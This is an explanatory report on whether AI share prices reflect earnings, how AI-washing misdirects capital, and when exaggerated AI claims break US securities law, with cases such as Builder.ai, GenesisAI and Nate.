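A second theory from the two Chicago economists predicts that AI shares could fall even if AI succeeds. Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) begins with a new technology that only a few small companies use. Its failure would barely affect the wider economy, so investors can spread the risk by holding many other shares. As the technology spreads, its failure would hurt the whole economy, and investors can no longer diversify the risk away. They demand a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay. Good news about profits raises share prices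 at first, and then the growing risk pulls them down.

The result looks like a bubble even though nobody has made a mistake. It also looks more predictable in hindsight than it was at the time, because people remember only the technologies that succeeded as revolutions. Pástor and Veronesi found support for this explanation in the internet boom, when the Nasdaq's beta doubled between 1997 and 2002. They also found support in American railway shares before the Civil War, which fell more than other shares up to and during 1857.

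Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original computer code and found that the bubble depends on the simple version's artificial assumption that the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on one fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected decision from never adopting to adopting immediately, and the risk jumps. When companies can adopt the technology whenever it suits them, the expected date moves gradually, the risk builds up slowly, and share prices rise throughout. The two earlier economists had reported that this more realistic version behaved similarly, but for that version they had shown the ratio of market value to book value, which can fall while the share price is still rising.

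The dot-com crash also fits the theory poorly, because the theory requires prices to fall while profits are still improving, and the profitability of dot-com companies fell along with their shares. Gutierrez and Ready combined the companies held by five large AI funds and found that profits and share prices rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. They conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, the spread of the technology is unlikely to be the cause.

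That finding supports the view that AI share prices have followed profits. But the five funds' holdings date from January 2026, when a fund manager looking for AI companies would naturally have owned the ones that had already done well. Some of the joint rise in profits and prices therefore comes from choosing the companies after the fact.

The case that earnings explain the price jumps is strongest among companies that sell equipment to data centres. Tully (2026), in *Meet the 'AI Centurions'*, followed six companies, five of them data-centre suppliers, whose combined market value rose from $90 billion in mid-2023 to about $1 trillion in July 2026. Western Digital, which makes hard drives, went from a loss of $1.7 billion in its 2023 financial year to a profit of $6.4 billion over its latest four quarters. It had sold all it could make in 2026. These companies had customers and rising profits,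 which can explain a price increase without any effect from a company's name.

The increase may still have been too large or too small. In July 2026 investors were paying between 29 times yearly earnings, for the turbine maker GE Vernova, and 88 times, for Seagate, another hard-drive maker. Seagate's profits would have to grow 4.4-fold to bring its ratio down to 20 at the same share price. That would take about four years if profits grew at 44% a year, its revenue growth rate in the latest reported quarter.

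Such growth depends on a few large customers. Tully puts spending on AI infrastructure at $35 billion in 2023 and at a yearly rate of $650 billion in 2026, with $1 trillion or more expected in 2027. South lists the spending plans of Alphabet ($175 billion to $185 billion in 2026) and Amazon (about $200 billion) next to Nvidia's revenue, as signs that all three are serious AI businesses. But the money Alphabet and Amazon spend on chips is a cost to them and revenue to Nvidia, so it is evidence of demand for Nvidia's products but doesn't show whether Alphabet and Amazon will earn the money back.

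If they don't, they will buy less, and today's earnings will prove a poor basis for valuing the suppliers. A share priced at 29 times earnings costs 58 times earnings if profits halve. But a falling price-to-earnings ratio would not prove that investors had been foolish. According to Advisor Perspectives, the simplest lesson of Pástor and Veronesi's work is that these ratios should decline for AI companies as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer, because investors will no longer be paying for the small chance of an enormous success.

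## Does hype send capital to the wrong companies?

Hype sends some capital to the wrong companies, but known AI-washers have raised a tiny amount compared with total spending on AI. The evidence that hype makes investors overpay is much stronger than the evidence that it diverts money from better uses.

### Overpaying and waste

When someone pays another trader $100 for a share worth $20, the buyer loses $80 and the seller gains $80, but the company gets no new money. Allbirds' share price rose 582% on 15 April 2026. The company did not start selling new shares until late that month, so people who bought on the 15th paid other traders.

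Capital goes to the wrong company only when it pays for something, such as staff or chips, that is worth less than what the money would have produced elsewhere. A company might raise the money by selling overpriced shares, or venture capitalists might back a start-up because of its label. Funds with fashionable names can add to demand and make both easier. Managers can also spend existing money on projects that shareholders currently like.

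Li argues that AI-washing diverts investment towards companies that only talk about AI, and that this harms shareholders through misallocated capital and missed innovation. Li's tests cover staff, patents, fund holdings and returns, so they don't track whether the diverted money was put to worse use.

### What buyers of new shares lose

Let V be a company's true value before it sells new shares, P its market value and F the money it raises. Because the new shares sell at the market price, the buyers receive a fraction F / (P + F) of the company. The company is then worth V + F, since it has the cash as well as the old business. The buyers' stake is therefore worth F × (V + F) / (P + F), and subtracting that from the F they paid gives

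buyers' loss = F × (P − V) / (P + F)

Suppose a company is worth $20 million but the market values it at $140 million, which is close to Allbirds' market value before and after its jump. If it raises $50 million by selling new shares at that price, the buyers own 26.3% of a company worth $70 million. Their stake is worth $18.4 million, so they lose $31.6 million and the old shareholders gain the same amount.

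| Money raised | Buyers' share of the company | Buyers' loss | Loss per dollar invested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 6.7% | $8.0 million | 80 cents |
| $50 million | 26.3% | $31.6 million | 63 cents |
| $200 million | 58.8% | $70.6 million | 35 cents |

Buyers lose less per dollar in a bigger sale because they end up owning more of the cash they put in.

The economy has lost nothing so far, because the formula assumes that the $50 million is still worth $50 million. If the company spends it on equipment that turns out to be worth $25 million, the other $25 million is wasted. The buyers' loss rises to $38.2 million, and the old shareholders bear the rest of the waste. If the equipment is worth $60 million instead, the economy gains $10 million while the buyers still lose $28.9 million, so a share sale can finance a good project even when its buyers lose heavily.

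Smartbird, formerly Allbirds, sold shares for $15.4 million in the second quarter. At the late-October price of $2.14, those shares were worth $5.5 million, so buyers who kept them had lost about $10 million before any dividends. The later price is only a rough guide to what the shares were worth in spring. The $15.4 million covers only about four months of the company's overheads at their second-quarter rate, so much of it may have gone toward keeping the company open.

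### AI talk before a share sale

Managers benefit most from a high share price just before the company sells shares. Li reports in a conference poster that companies sharply increased their AI talk on earnings calls in the week before a seasoned equity offering, a sale of new shares by a listed company, but that AI staff did not rise as a share of their workforce. The market's reward for AI talk on these calls was about seven times as large as at other times.

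The poster puts the usual reward for one standard deviation more talk at 0.2%, so seven times that is about 1.4%. For a company worth $2 billion, that adds $28 million to its market value. If the company then sells $200 million of shares, the formula gives the buyers a loss of 200 × 28 / 2,228, or about $2.5 million. That is a little over 1% of the money raised, a useful gain for the old shareholders but far less than the 63 cents in the dollar that a microcap's buyers could lose.

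The sevenfold figure may also be too high. A company whose shares fall after an earnings call can postpone its offering, so the companies that went ahead would be the ones whose calls investors liked, whatever the managers had said about AI. A company raising money for an AI project also has an honest reason to discuss it, and might plan to buy the technology instead of hiring people to build it. Li's poster reports the result in one sentence, without the number of offerings or a margin of error, and the main text of the July 2025 paper does not include it. The finding is good evidence of a motive, but weak evidence of how much money moves as a result.

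### Start-ups with an AI label

Venture capitalists usually buy new shares directly from start-ups, so a misleading label can bring money straight into the company.

The best-known figure on mislabelled AI start-ups predates ChatGPT. For *The State of AI 2019*, the London investment firm MMC Ventures (2019) individually reviewed 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in 13 European countries and found evidence that AI was material to what 1,580 of them offered. Barclays (2019), announcing the results, said that 40% of the "AI" companies showed little evidence of AI. The exact share is 44%, because MMC rounded the 1,580 companies, or 56%, up to "approximately 60%".

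The Quint, citing Forbes, reported that third-party websites had often classified the companies as AI start-ups, so the figure was not a count of companies that had lied, as many headlines suggested. MMC's head of research thought most of the companies knew how others were describing them, but failing to correct a directory is less serious than inventing a product.

They had a reason to stay quiet, since start-ups with an AI label could attract 15% to 50% more funding than other technology companies, according to HEC Paris. That range does not show how much extra the 1,250 companies without material AI collected. MMC thought part of the gap was justified, because AI companies took longer to build a first product and needed larger, better-paid teams. It attributed the rest to too much money for too few companies. Venture investment in young AI companies had grown 15-fold in five years, and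 MMC advised investors to consider whether they were willing to "overpay". It expected the funding gap to shrink as AI start-ups became common.

That prediction now looks wrong, at least in the United States. Carta, whose software keeps the share registers of many American start-ups, found that in 2025 AI companies raised more money at higher valuations than other companies at every stage from Series A (usually the first large funding round) onward. The median AI valuation was 38% higher than the median for other companies at Series A and 193% higher at Series E and beyond (Walker, 2026, *State of Private Markets*).

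The gap appears to have widened in 2026. *Real VC Round Benchmarks Seed Through Series B* (Walker, 2026) gave a median of $90 million for AI companies at Series A, and Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026), which covers the first quarter, gave $55 million for non-AI companies. If Carta measured both in the same way, the premium was about 64%. The median was about $300 million for companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

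A higher valuation sends a start-up more money only if the round is also larger. Suppose two companies each raise $15 million, one at a valuation of $90 million including the new money and the other at $55 million. The first gives its investors 16.7% of the company and the second gives 27.3%, but both have $15 million to spend. AI companies also raised larger rounds, and more than 60% of the $30.4 billion that start-ups raised on Carta in the first quarter of 2026 went to them. In *AI Is the Clear Outlier at the Seed Stage Right Now*, Walker (2026) examined 1,346 American seed rounds and found that even among the smallest deals, AI was far ahead of every other sector in both valuation and round size.

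None of these figures isolates the effect of the label. Investors may pay more for AI companies because those companies are growing faster, and the biggest premiums go to developers of foundation models, which do have AI. A better test would follow start-ups that investors funded as AI companies but that later turned out to have no AI.

### The collapse of Builder.ai

The largest failure that people cite as AI-washing is Builder.ai, a London company that promised to make building software as easy as talking to its AI assistant, Natasha. After its founding in 2016, it raised about $450 million from investors including Microsoft and the Qatar Investment Authority, according to The Deep Dive's *The Fall of Builder.ai*. Its last funding round valued it at about $1.5 billion.

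Investors had some warning. A 2019 *Wall Street Journal* article had raised doubts about Builder.ai, and a former executive had alleged in a lawsuit that the company misled investors (Daily Sabah, *How Microsoft-backed Builder.ai, once valued at $1.5B, collapsed*).

Builder.ai collapsed after overstating its sales. In March 2025 it confirmed that it had cut its revenue estimates for the second half of 2024 by about 25% and hired auditors to examine two years of accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed AI Firm Hires Auditors After Overstating Sales* (2025). Viola Credit, an Israeli firm that had lent it $50 million the year before, then seized $37 million, leaving it with $5 million. In May the chief executive said the company would file for bankruptcy, as Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025).

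Builder.ai's lenders lost patience because the company had told them to expect $220 million in sales for 2024 and the real figure was about $50 million, according to people familiar with the matter (Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025)). The Edge Singapore, which carried the same story, called Builder.ai's collapse the biggest of any AI start-up since ChatGPT's release.

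In the following weeks, a more colourful explanation spread, that 700 engineers in India had been pretending to be the chatbot Natasha. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, repeated it, but after talking to former Builder.ai engineers he published a correction saying it was untrue (Orosz 2025, *The Pulse #137*). Human developers may well have written much of the customers' software, but that is different from impersonating a chatbot.

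Builder.ai's investors clearly lost capital, but the company is a doubtful example of AI-washing because inflated sales would have misled investors in any industry. The AI label may have made its fast reported growth easier to believe, though nobody can tell how much less it would have raised without the label. The investors lost more than the economy did, because some customers got working software.

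### Funds named after a fashion

Investment funds can use fashionable names too. Cooper, Rau and Huseyin Gulen studied 296 American mutual funds that changed their names. Funds that changed their names to match a popular investment style lost about 5% of their assets to unusual withdrawals in the year before the change, according to Rau. In the year after, they took in an extra 30%, although their performance was no better than before.

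Fund names seem to have mattered more than strategies. Many renamed funds did not change what they invested in, yet they grew at about the same rate as those that did, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Mutual Fund Name Change May Equal Gain* (2004). Funds that spent nothing on advertising also grew. Over the next year, the renamed funds trailed funds that owned similar shares by an average of 2.3%.

PLANSPONSOR reported that the average fund had $299 million and gained $65 million from the change, so the 296 funds together attracted more than $19 billion. That total is probably too high because it multiplies the average percentage gain, about 22%, by the average fund size, which overstates the total if small funds gained the largest percentages. Suppose a $20 million fund gains 40% and a $580 million fund gains 4%. The average gain is 22% and the average size is $300 million, so this method gives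 a total of $132 million, but the two funds gained only about $31 million.

When a fund adopts a fashionable name but keeps its portfolio, new investors' money goes to the same unfashionable shares the fund already owned. Those investors may have been cheated of the popular style they wanted, but their money creates no extra demand for companies in the fashionable sector.

Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade like a company's, usually buy what their names promise. *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (2023), by Itzhak Ben-David, Francesco Franzoni and two co-authors, studied specialised ETFs, which cover a narrow industry or theme. After adjusting for risk, these funds lost about 30% over their first five years, and high fees could not explain the loss. The paper found that the shares these funds held were already overpriced at launch, because providers choose themes that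 have recently done well and are getting a lot of attention.

AI-themed ETFs fit this description. They took in a record $8.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *As soon as a name change, will it take off*, a second-hand account of industry data. Providers launched 18 such funds in 2024 and eight in 2025, compared with 10 cryptocurrency and blockchain funds in 2021 and 12 in 2022. If buyers of AI funds did as badly as the average in the Ben-David study, investing that $8.7 billion would cost them about $2.6 billion over five years.

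Most of that loss would be another investor's gain, because the funds buy existing shares. The inflow was less than 0.2% of Nvidia's market value in April 2026, so it could not have moved the largest AI shares much. It could have raised the share prices of smaller companies, which might then have sold new shares on better terms.

Professional managers do not seem to favor companies that only talk about AI. Li found that AI funds were more likely to own companies that hired AI staff. Across funds of every kind, one standard deviation more AI staff was associated with funds owning another 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points of a company's market value. For AI funds alone, the estimated effect on the amount held was positive but too imprecise to rely on. An investor who buys a broad AI fund to join the boom may therefore be overpaying for real AI companies rather than financing fake ones.

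### How overpriced shares change what companies build

Managers can misdirect capital even without raising new money. Suppose a project costs $10 million and will eventually return $6 million, but announcing it will add $15 million to the company's market value for a year. As with adopting a fashionable name, a manager will go ahead if they give today's share price a weight of more than about 21% (4/19) and long-run value the rest. But a name change costs very little, while this project destroys $4 million of real resources.

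In *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment* (2009), Polk and Sapienza tested whether overpriced companies invest more. They identified overpriced companies by their discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' accounting judgements. Companies with high accruals invested more than expected. The effect was stronger when shares changed hands often, and frequent trading suggests impatient shareholders. Companies that invested unusually heavily later had low share returns. The share price is not the only possible cause, because managers who flatter the accounts may also overinvest for other reasons.

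Overpriced shares can also help a company that has good projects but no other way to pay for them, because selling those shares is a cheap way to raise money. In *Do Stock Prices Influence Corporate Decisions?* (2013), Campello and Graham examined non-technology companies during the 1990s boom, when enthusiasm for technology raised many other share prices as well. Companies that had trouble raising money issued shares at the high prices and invested the proceeds.

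Both effects could operate in the AI boom, but the available evidence, which comes from China, leans towards the worse one. Among Wen and Guo's listed companies with the most trouble raising money, each additional standard deviation of AI talk was followed three quarters later by real investment that was 0.022 standard deviations lower. That is a tiny effect, but Campello and Graham's result would have suggested an increase.

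Wen and Guo also compared companies before and after ChatGPT's release, selecting those that already talked a lot about AI but invested little. After the release, these companies' AI talk rose by 0.385 standard deviations relative to others in their industries, and their investment index fell by 0.215. Chance alone would usually produce the opposite pattern, because companies picked for extreme values tend to drift back towards the average. This result is therefore more convincing than the small effect above. It does not establish that the talk caused the fall in investment, since a struggling company might both talk more about AI and invest less.

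### Fewer patents in industries with more AI talk

If AI-washing draws money and staff away from honest companies, a whole industry might invent less. Wen and Guo tested this by comparing Chinese industries year by year. A one-unit rise in an industry's average AI talk came with 12.3% fewer applications for high-quality patents a year later and 15.8% fewer after two years. In industries where AI was an especially popular subject, the two-year fall was 21.5%.

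These percentages are too large because the regression used the logarithm of patent applications. A coefficient of −0.158 therefore means a fall of 14.6%, not 15.8%, and the other two percentages become 11.6% and 19.3%.

The larger problem is that the unit is one standard deviation among individual companies. For an industry's average to rise by a full unit, its typical company would have to become unusually talkative. A rise of 0.2 units seems more plausible and would mean about 3% fewer patents after two years.

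The index also counts honest talk, so an industry can score high because its companies both talk a lot and invest a lot. An industry that is running out of its own inventions might start talking about AI, in which case its patents would have declined anyway. Wen and Guo controlled for research spending and industry concentration, but did not trace whether money or engineers moved from honest companies to exaggerating ones. They also report that productivity fell at AI-washing companies one to two years later, without publishing the estimates.

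Wen and Guo also cite Qiang and Li (2025), who found that applications for substantive invention patents grew more slowly in industries with a high concentration of AI-themed shares. A company can belong to the AI theme without exaggerating anything, so this is only indirect evidence about AI-washing. The two results are reason for concern, but they don't establish that AI-washing crowds out innovation.

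### What a boom can pay for

Many economists think an overheated market can be useful. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups that first received venture capital in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt than those first funded in cold markets. But the hot-market start-ups that went public were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Plentiful money seems to have let investors fund riskier and more original ideas.

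A high failure rate is poor evidence of misdirected capital. Suppose $10 million can back either a safe start-up with a 50% chance of being worth $30 million or an unconventional one with a 10% chance of being worth $200 million, and that either is worth nothing if it fails. The safe one is worth $15 million on average and the unconventional one $20 million, so backing the unconventional one creates more value on average even though it fails nine times out of ten.

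*Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (2022), by Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, covers American patents from 1926 to 2010. During speculative periods, the stock market put a higher value on companies' inventions, but measures based on real outcomes did not rise to match. Investors were overpaying for inventions that were about as useful as those of calmer years.

Booms can also leave behind assets that other companies use later. Telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers needed, and their shareholders lost heavily, but internet companies later used the cable cheaply. AI chips lose value faster than buried cable, so idle ones would be less useful to later companies. Data-centre buildings and connections to the power grid should last longer than the chips.

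This defence works for companies that are really attempting something, such as a former shoe company that buys GPUs and rents them out badly, because customers still get to use the chips. It fails when a company makes up an AI product. That leaves no experiment to learn from and no equipment to sell afterwards, so the money would have been better spent on almost any genuine attempt, even one that failed.

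### Known AI-washers and total AI spending

Builder.ai raised about $450 million. American authorities have charged the founders of Nate, a shopping app, and Joonko, a recruitment start-up, over AI claims. Nate raised more than $40 million and Joonko at least $21 million. The total for all three is about $510 million, even if all of Builder.ai's money counts as the proceeds of AI-washing.

Spending on AI infrastructure was running at $650 billion a year in mid-2026, according to Tully. The three start-ups' lifetime total equals about 0.08% of a year's spending at that rate, and 2.8% of the $18 billion or more that AI start-ups on Carta raised in a single quarter.

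These are only the detected cases. If the true total were 20 times as large, at about $10 billion, it would still be 1.6% of one year's infrastructure spending. Empty talk by listed companies probably adds little. If each of the 246 AI-washing incidents Li counted had added 0.25% to the value of a $2 billion company, the total would be about $1.2 billion of market value, and very little of it would reach the companies as cash unless they sold shares.

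A pricing error at a real AI company could be much more expensive. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens* (2026) cites three Anthropic funding rounds, of $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May 2026. The last round valued the company at $900 billion before the new money and $965 billion after it. OpenAI was reportedly seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion that September.

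If Anthropic had been worth half of the $900 billion, the buyers would have lost 65 × 450 / 965, or about $30 billion, under the formula for share sales. That is almost sixty times what the three start-ups raised. The example doesn't suggest that the price was too high, and if it had been too low by the same amount, the shares would have been a bargain. Either way, the company would have had $65 billion to spend on AI.

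Companies that are honest about AI could waste even more money by building too many data centres. If a tenth of the $650 billion went on capacity that nobody needed, the loss would be $65 billion, more than 120 times what the three start-ups raised.

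## When does an exaggerated AI claim break securities law, and who has been charged?

An exaggerated AI claim breaks US securities law if it misstates a fact that matters to investors, is connected to a sale of securities, and comes from someone who knew or should have known it was untrue. Vague enthusiasm is usually legal. Since March 2024, the SEC and the Justice Department have mostly pursued small investment advisers and young companies. Most of the executives charged criminally allegedly also invented customers or revenue. The clearest exception is Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, whose case is mainly about whether AI or people placed the orders.

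### What the SEC has to prove

Rule 10b-5 is the main American rule against securities fraud. It covers false statements and also deceptive schemes, such as a staged product demonstration. In a case about a statement, the SEC has to prove that the statement was false and material, that the speaker acted with scienter, and that the statement was connected to a purchase or sale of securities.

A half-truth can count as a false statement. If a company announces that software handles its customers' orders but omits that employees retype each one, it misleads investors even if the software exists. Saying nothing about AI is safer, because a company has no general duty to tell investors that it doesn't use AI.

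A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If it concerns an event that may never happen, courts consider both the event's probability and its size, as the Supreme Court explained in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Suppose a company has a 10% chance of winning an AI contract that would add $50 million to its value. The prospect is worth about $5 million, which is a quarter of the value of a $20 million company but 0.05% of the value of a $10 billion one. A false claim about the contract could therefore be fraud at the smaller company but immaterial at the larger one.

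A price jump is useful evidence that a claim was material, but AI talk rarely moves a share price enough to provide that evidence. The 0.25% gain that Li found is far too small to detect in one company's shares. Private start-ups have no market price, so the SEC has to rely on what their investors read and asked about.

Scienter means an intent to deceive, though most courts also accept recklessness, which is carelessness so extreme that it comes close to knowing the claim is false. A chief executive who honestly misunderstood an engineer's report would lack scienter, however wrong the resulting claim was. Internal messages are therefore important evidence of what executives knew.

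The connection to a sale is easy to show for a listed company, because people trade its shares every day. For a start-up, the sale is normally a funding round.

Investors who sue for damages also have to prove that the false statement caused their losses, but the SEC does not have to. Criminal prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, while the SEC only has to show that its allegations are more likely true than not.

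### Where carelessness is enough

Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 covers people who offer or sell securities, and the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that two of its three parts do not require scienter. Investment advisers, who owe their clients a duty of loyalty and care, face similar rules under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940.

| Rule | Conduct covered | State of mind the SEC must prove |
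| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 10b-5 | Deception connected with buying or selling securities | Intent or recklessness |
| Section 17(a)(1) | A scheme to defraud in selling securities | Intent or recklessness |
| Section 17(a)(2) | Obtaining money through a false statement in selling securities | Negligence |
| Section 17(a)(3) | A practice that deceives the buyer of securities | Negligence |
| Advisers Act, Section 206(2) | Misleading an adviser's clients | Negligence |

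The SEC often uses several of these rules at once. In its case against Saniger, it alleged that he acted knowingly or recklessly under Rule 10b-5, and "knowingly, recklessly, or negligently" under the last two parts of Section 17(a). The SEC could therefore win part of the case without proving that he meant to deceive anyone.

The SEC's Marketing Rule goes further for registered advisers, who may not advertise a material fact without a reasonable basis for believing they could prove it if the SEC asked. This makes advisers' AI claims much easier to police, because a firm must be able to produce evidence that its model exists, rather than the SEC having to prove that it doesn't. Advisers also need written procedures for preventing false statements, so the SEC can charge a firm both for a false claim and for having no system to catch it.

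### Puffery and forecasts

Courts treat puffery, such as a claim to be "revolutionary" or "cutting-edge", as immaterial. This defence weakens as the language becomes more specific, and it is weakest when the answer to an investor's direct question contains a number.

Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a listed company can defeat a shareholder lawsuit over a forecast if it gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the shareholders cannot show that the speaker knew the forecast was false. This defense applies only to private lawsuits, not to cases brought by the SEC or prosecutors. It also excludes initial public offerings and statements about the present. A start-up selling shares to venture capitalists cannot use it, but can still argue under an older court doctrine that specific warnings kept a forecast from being misleading.

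A warning that a forecast might not come true is little use if the forecast had no basis. GenesisAI, a Miami start-up, ran an online marketplace where companies could find and use AI models. In 2019 it showed investors a graph forecasting that its revenue would rise from zero in mid-2020 to $250 million in 2024, with a note that this was "not guaranteed". According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026), GenesisAI had no customer commitments at the time. It had no revenue until 2022, when it took in about $8,000, mostly from hosting a conference, and it took in about $40,000 in 2024.

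GenesisAI also told investors that it was worth $7.5 million in 2019 and $204 million in 2022. Its founder, Archil Cheishvili, had chosen both figures alone by comparing the company with far more advanced ones. The "over 25 partnerships" it claimed were non-binding memoranda of understanding, and Cheishvili told an investor that the company had a waitlist when it had none. GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people, an average of about $1,300 each.

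The SEC charged GenesisAI and Cheishvili only under Section 17(a)(2), alleging negligence. Both settled in August 2026 without admitting the allegations, according to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026). Cheishvili agreed to pay $109,185, including interest and a $50,000 penalty, which is about 2% of the money raised. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the note on the graph should have protected him.

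GenesisAI's marketplace was real and offered about 35 AI models at launch. So the company exaggerated its customers and prospects much more than its technology, and a start-up in any other industry could have made the same false claims.

### Three sentences, tested

It is nearly always legal for a company to tell investors, "We are exploring AI." The statement would be false only if nobody at the company was exploring AI at all, and one employee testing a chatbot might be enough to make it true. Few reasonable investors would value a company differently because of it. The legal risk rises if a microcap puts the sentence at the top of a press release and sells shares the same week, since that suggests its managers expected buyers to care.

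The claim "Our world-class AI will double our revenue next year" combines three kinds of statement. "World-class" is puffery. The doubling of revenue is a forecast, so a listed company that gave proper warnings would have a good defence against its shareholders, but the SEC could still question the basis for the forecast. "Our AI" states as a present fact that the company has AI, so warnings about the future would not protect a company that has none.

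"Our system is 90% automated" is the riskiest of these claims because someone can check it. It can also be true but misleading. If each order at a shopping service takes ten steps, and software performs nine of them, the service has automated 90% of the steps, but a person still has to work on every order to complete the last one.

An engineer could honestly use the 90% figure. But if an investor asked how often a human had to get involved, the accurate answer would be "every time". The difference matters because a service that needs a person for every order has to hire more people as it grows. To prove fraud under Rule 10b-5, the SEC would also have to show that the speaker knew, or recklessly ignored, how the investor would understand the number.

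A half-truth about a real AI system can be securities fraud, and GenesisAI's founder had to pay over forecasts that the SEC called negligent. Nisli (2026), in a law-journal post on AI start-ups, argues that founder optimism becomes securities fraud when the AI label is fabricated, which describes the worst cases well but makes the law sound narrower than it is.

### The first cases, against advisers

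In March 2024 the SEC settled its first two AI-washing cases, with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed to use AI and machine learning to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*. It had said the predictions would use clients' own data, but it had not built the technology to do this. Delphia admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making similar claims.

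Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found these claims false or misleading, and found that neither Global Predictions nor Delphia had adequate procedures to prevent such statements. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

The penalties were small and the SEC charged no individuals. These cases involved what the firms told clients about their services, so they don't establish how a court would treat an AI claim in a listed company's earnings call.

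Rimar Capital was a more serious case because it also raised money for itself. According to Seward & Kissel (2024), the SEC settled in October 2024 with the advisory firm, its parent company, its chief executive and a member of the parent's board over false claims about AI in automated trading, among other things. Law360's *SEC Says Adviser's $4M Scheme Included 'AI-Washing'* reports that the group raised nearly $4 million through a series of false promises. The chief executive and the board member paid a total of $310,000 in penalties.

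### Fraud at companies that sold AI

Several of the larger cases involve alleged lies about an AI company's customers, revenue or test results.

Ilit Raz founded Joonko, which raised at least $21 million and said it used AI to help employers find job candidates from underrepresented groups. The SEC sued Raz in June 2024, alleging false statements about Joonko's customers, users, revenue and technology, including fabricated testimonials, according to *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). Federal prosecutors in Manhattan brought criminal charges the same day. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director at the time, called the alleged scheme an "old school" fraud that used new buzzwords.

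Kubient, an advertising company, had a product that was supposed to use AI to detect fake views of online advertisements. In the documents for its initial public offering, Kubient claimed that the software had prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the software had analysed "no actual data", according to Quinn Emanuel. The agency sued former chief executive Paul Roberts, the former finance chief and the former chair of the board's audit committee. Only Roberts also faced a criminal case, which prosecutors described as accounting fraud. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

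In November 2024 prosecutors charged Joanna Smith-Griffin, founder of the education start-up AllHere, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). AllHere made a chatbot for schools, but the charges concerned false figures for its revenue and customers.

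The case against executives of iLearningEngines carries the heaviest possible punishment so far. The listed company sold what it described as AI-driven business automation and later went bankrupt. On 17 April 2026, prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed a 10-count indictment of its former chief executive, Harish Chidambaran, and its former finance chief, Farhan Naqvi. Prosecutors allege that the two men fabricated "virtually all" of the company's customer relationships and revenue (Carrier Management, 2026). They also described sham contracts, often supposedly worth tens of millions of dollars a year (CFO Dive).

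One of the charges, running a continuing financial crimes enterprise, carries a minimum sentence of 10 years. Securities fraud and wire fraud each carry a maximum of 20 years and no minimum.

Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) interprets the indictment as a sign that prosecutors will keep scrutinising companies that present themselves as AI businesses, even when the alleged misconduct is conventional accounting fraud. That prediction is reasonable, but one indictment is weak evidence for it, because prosecutors would presumably have charged executives with inventing customers, whatever the company sold. The AI label may have helped the company attract investors, but the government does not need to prove that it did.

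### Two companies that relied on hidden workers

Presto Automation and Nate both allegedly claimed that AI did work that people were doing, but the government treated them very differently.

Presto, a restaurant-technology company formerly listed on Nasdaq, told investors that its drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found that people had to step in on the great majority of orders, and that for a time another company owned the speech-recognition technology in every unit Presto had installed. Presto settled in January 2025. The SEC alleged negligence and imposed no financial penalty.

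Three months later, Saniger faced an SEC lawsuit and a criminal indictment. His harsher treatment is probably due more to differences in the alleged conduct than to the Justice Department's growing confidence in bringing AI cases, which is the explanation given in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*. Presto's product partly worked, and the SEC did not accuse the company of setting out to deceive. The allegations against Saniger include staged demonstrations and deliberate concealment.

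Saniger founded Nate in 2018. Its app was supposed to let people buy from any online shop with one tap, while AI chose the size, entered the address and paid. Before an early funding round, an employee at one venture fund successfully bought something through the app. The SEC alleges that the employee wrongly concluded that the app worked as Saniger had described.

The employee then asked how often a human had to get involved. In February 2020 Saniger replied that the automation succeeded between 93% and 97% of the time, and above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate. According to the SEC, workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing virtually all orders by hand. Two funds invested $4 million each that spring.

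Nate raised about $34 million more in June 2021, after telling investors that its neural networks could understand web pages and shop "in the same way consumers do". Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares. That month an employee messaged him that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. He also allegedly gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could process those investors' orders quickly. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, he limited access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and told employees the figure was a trade secret.

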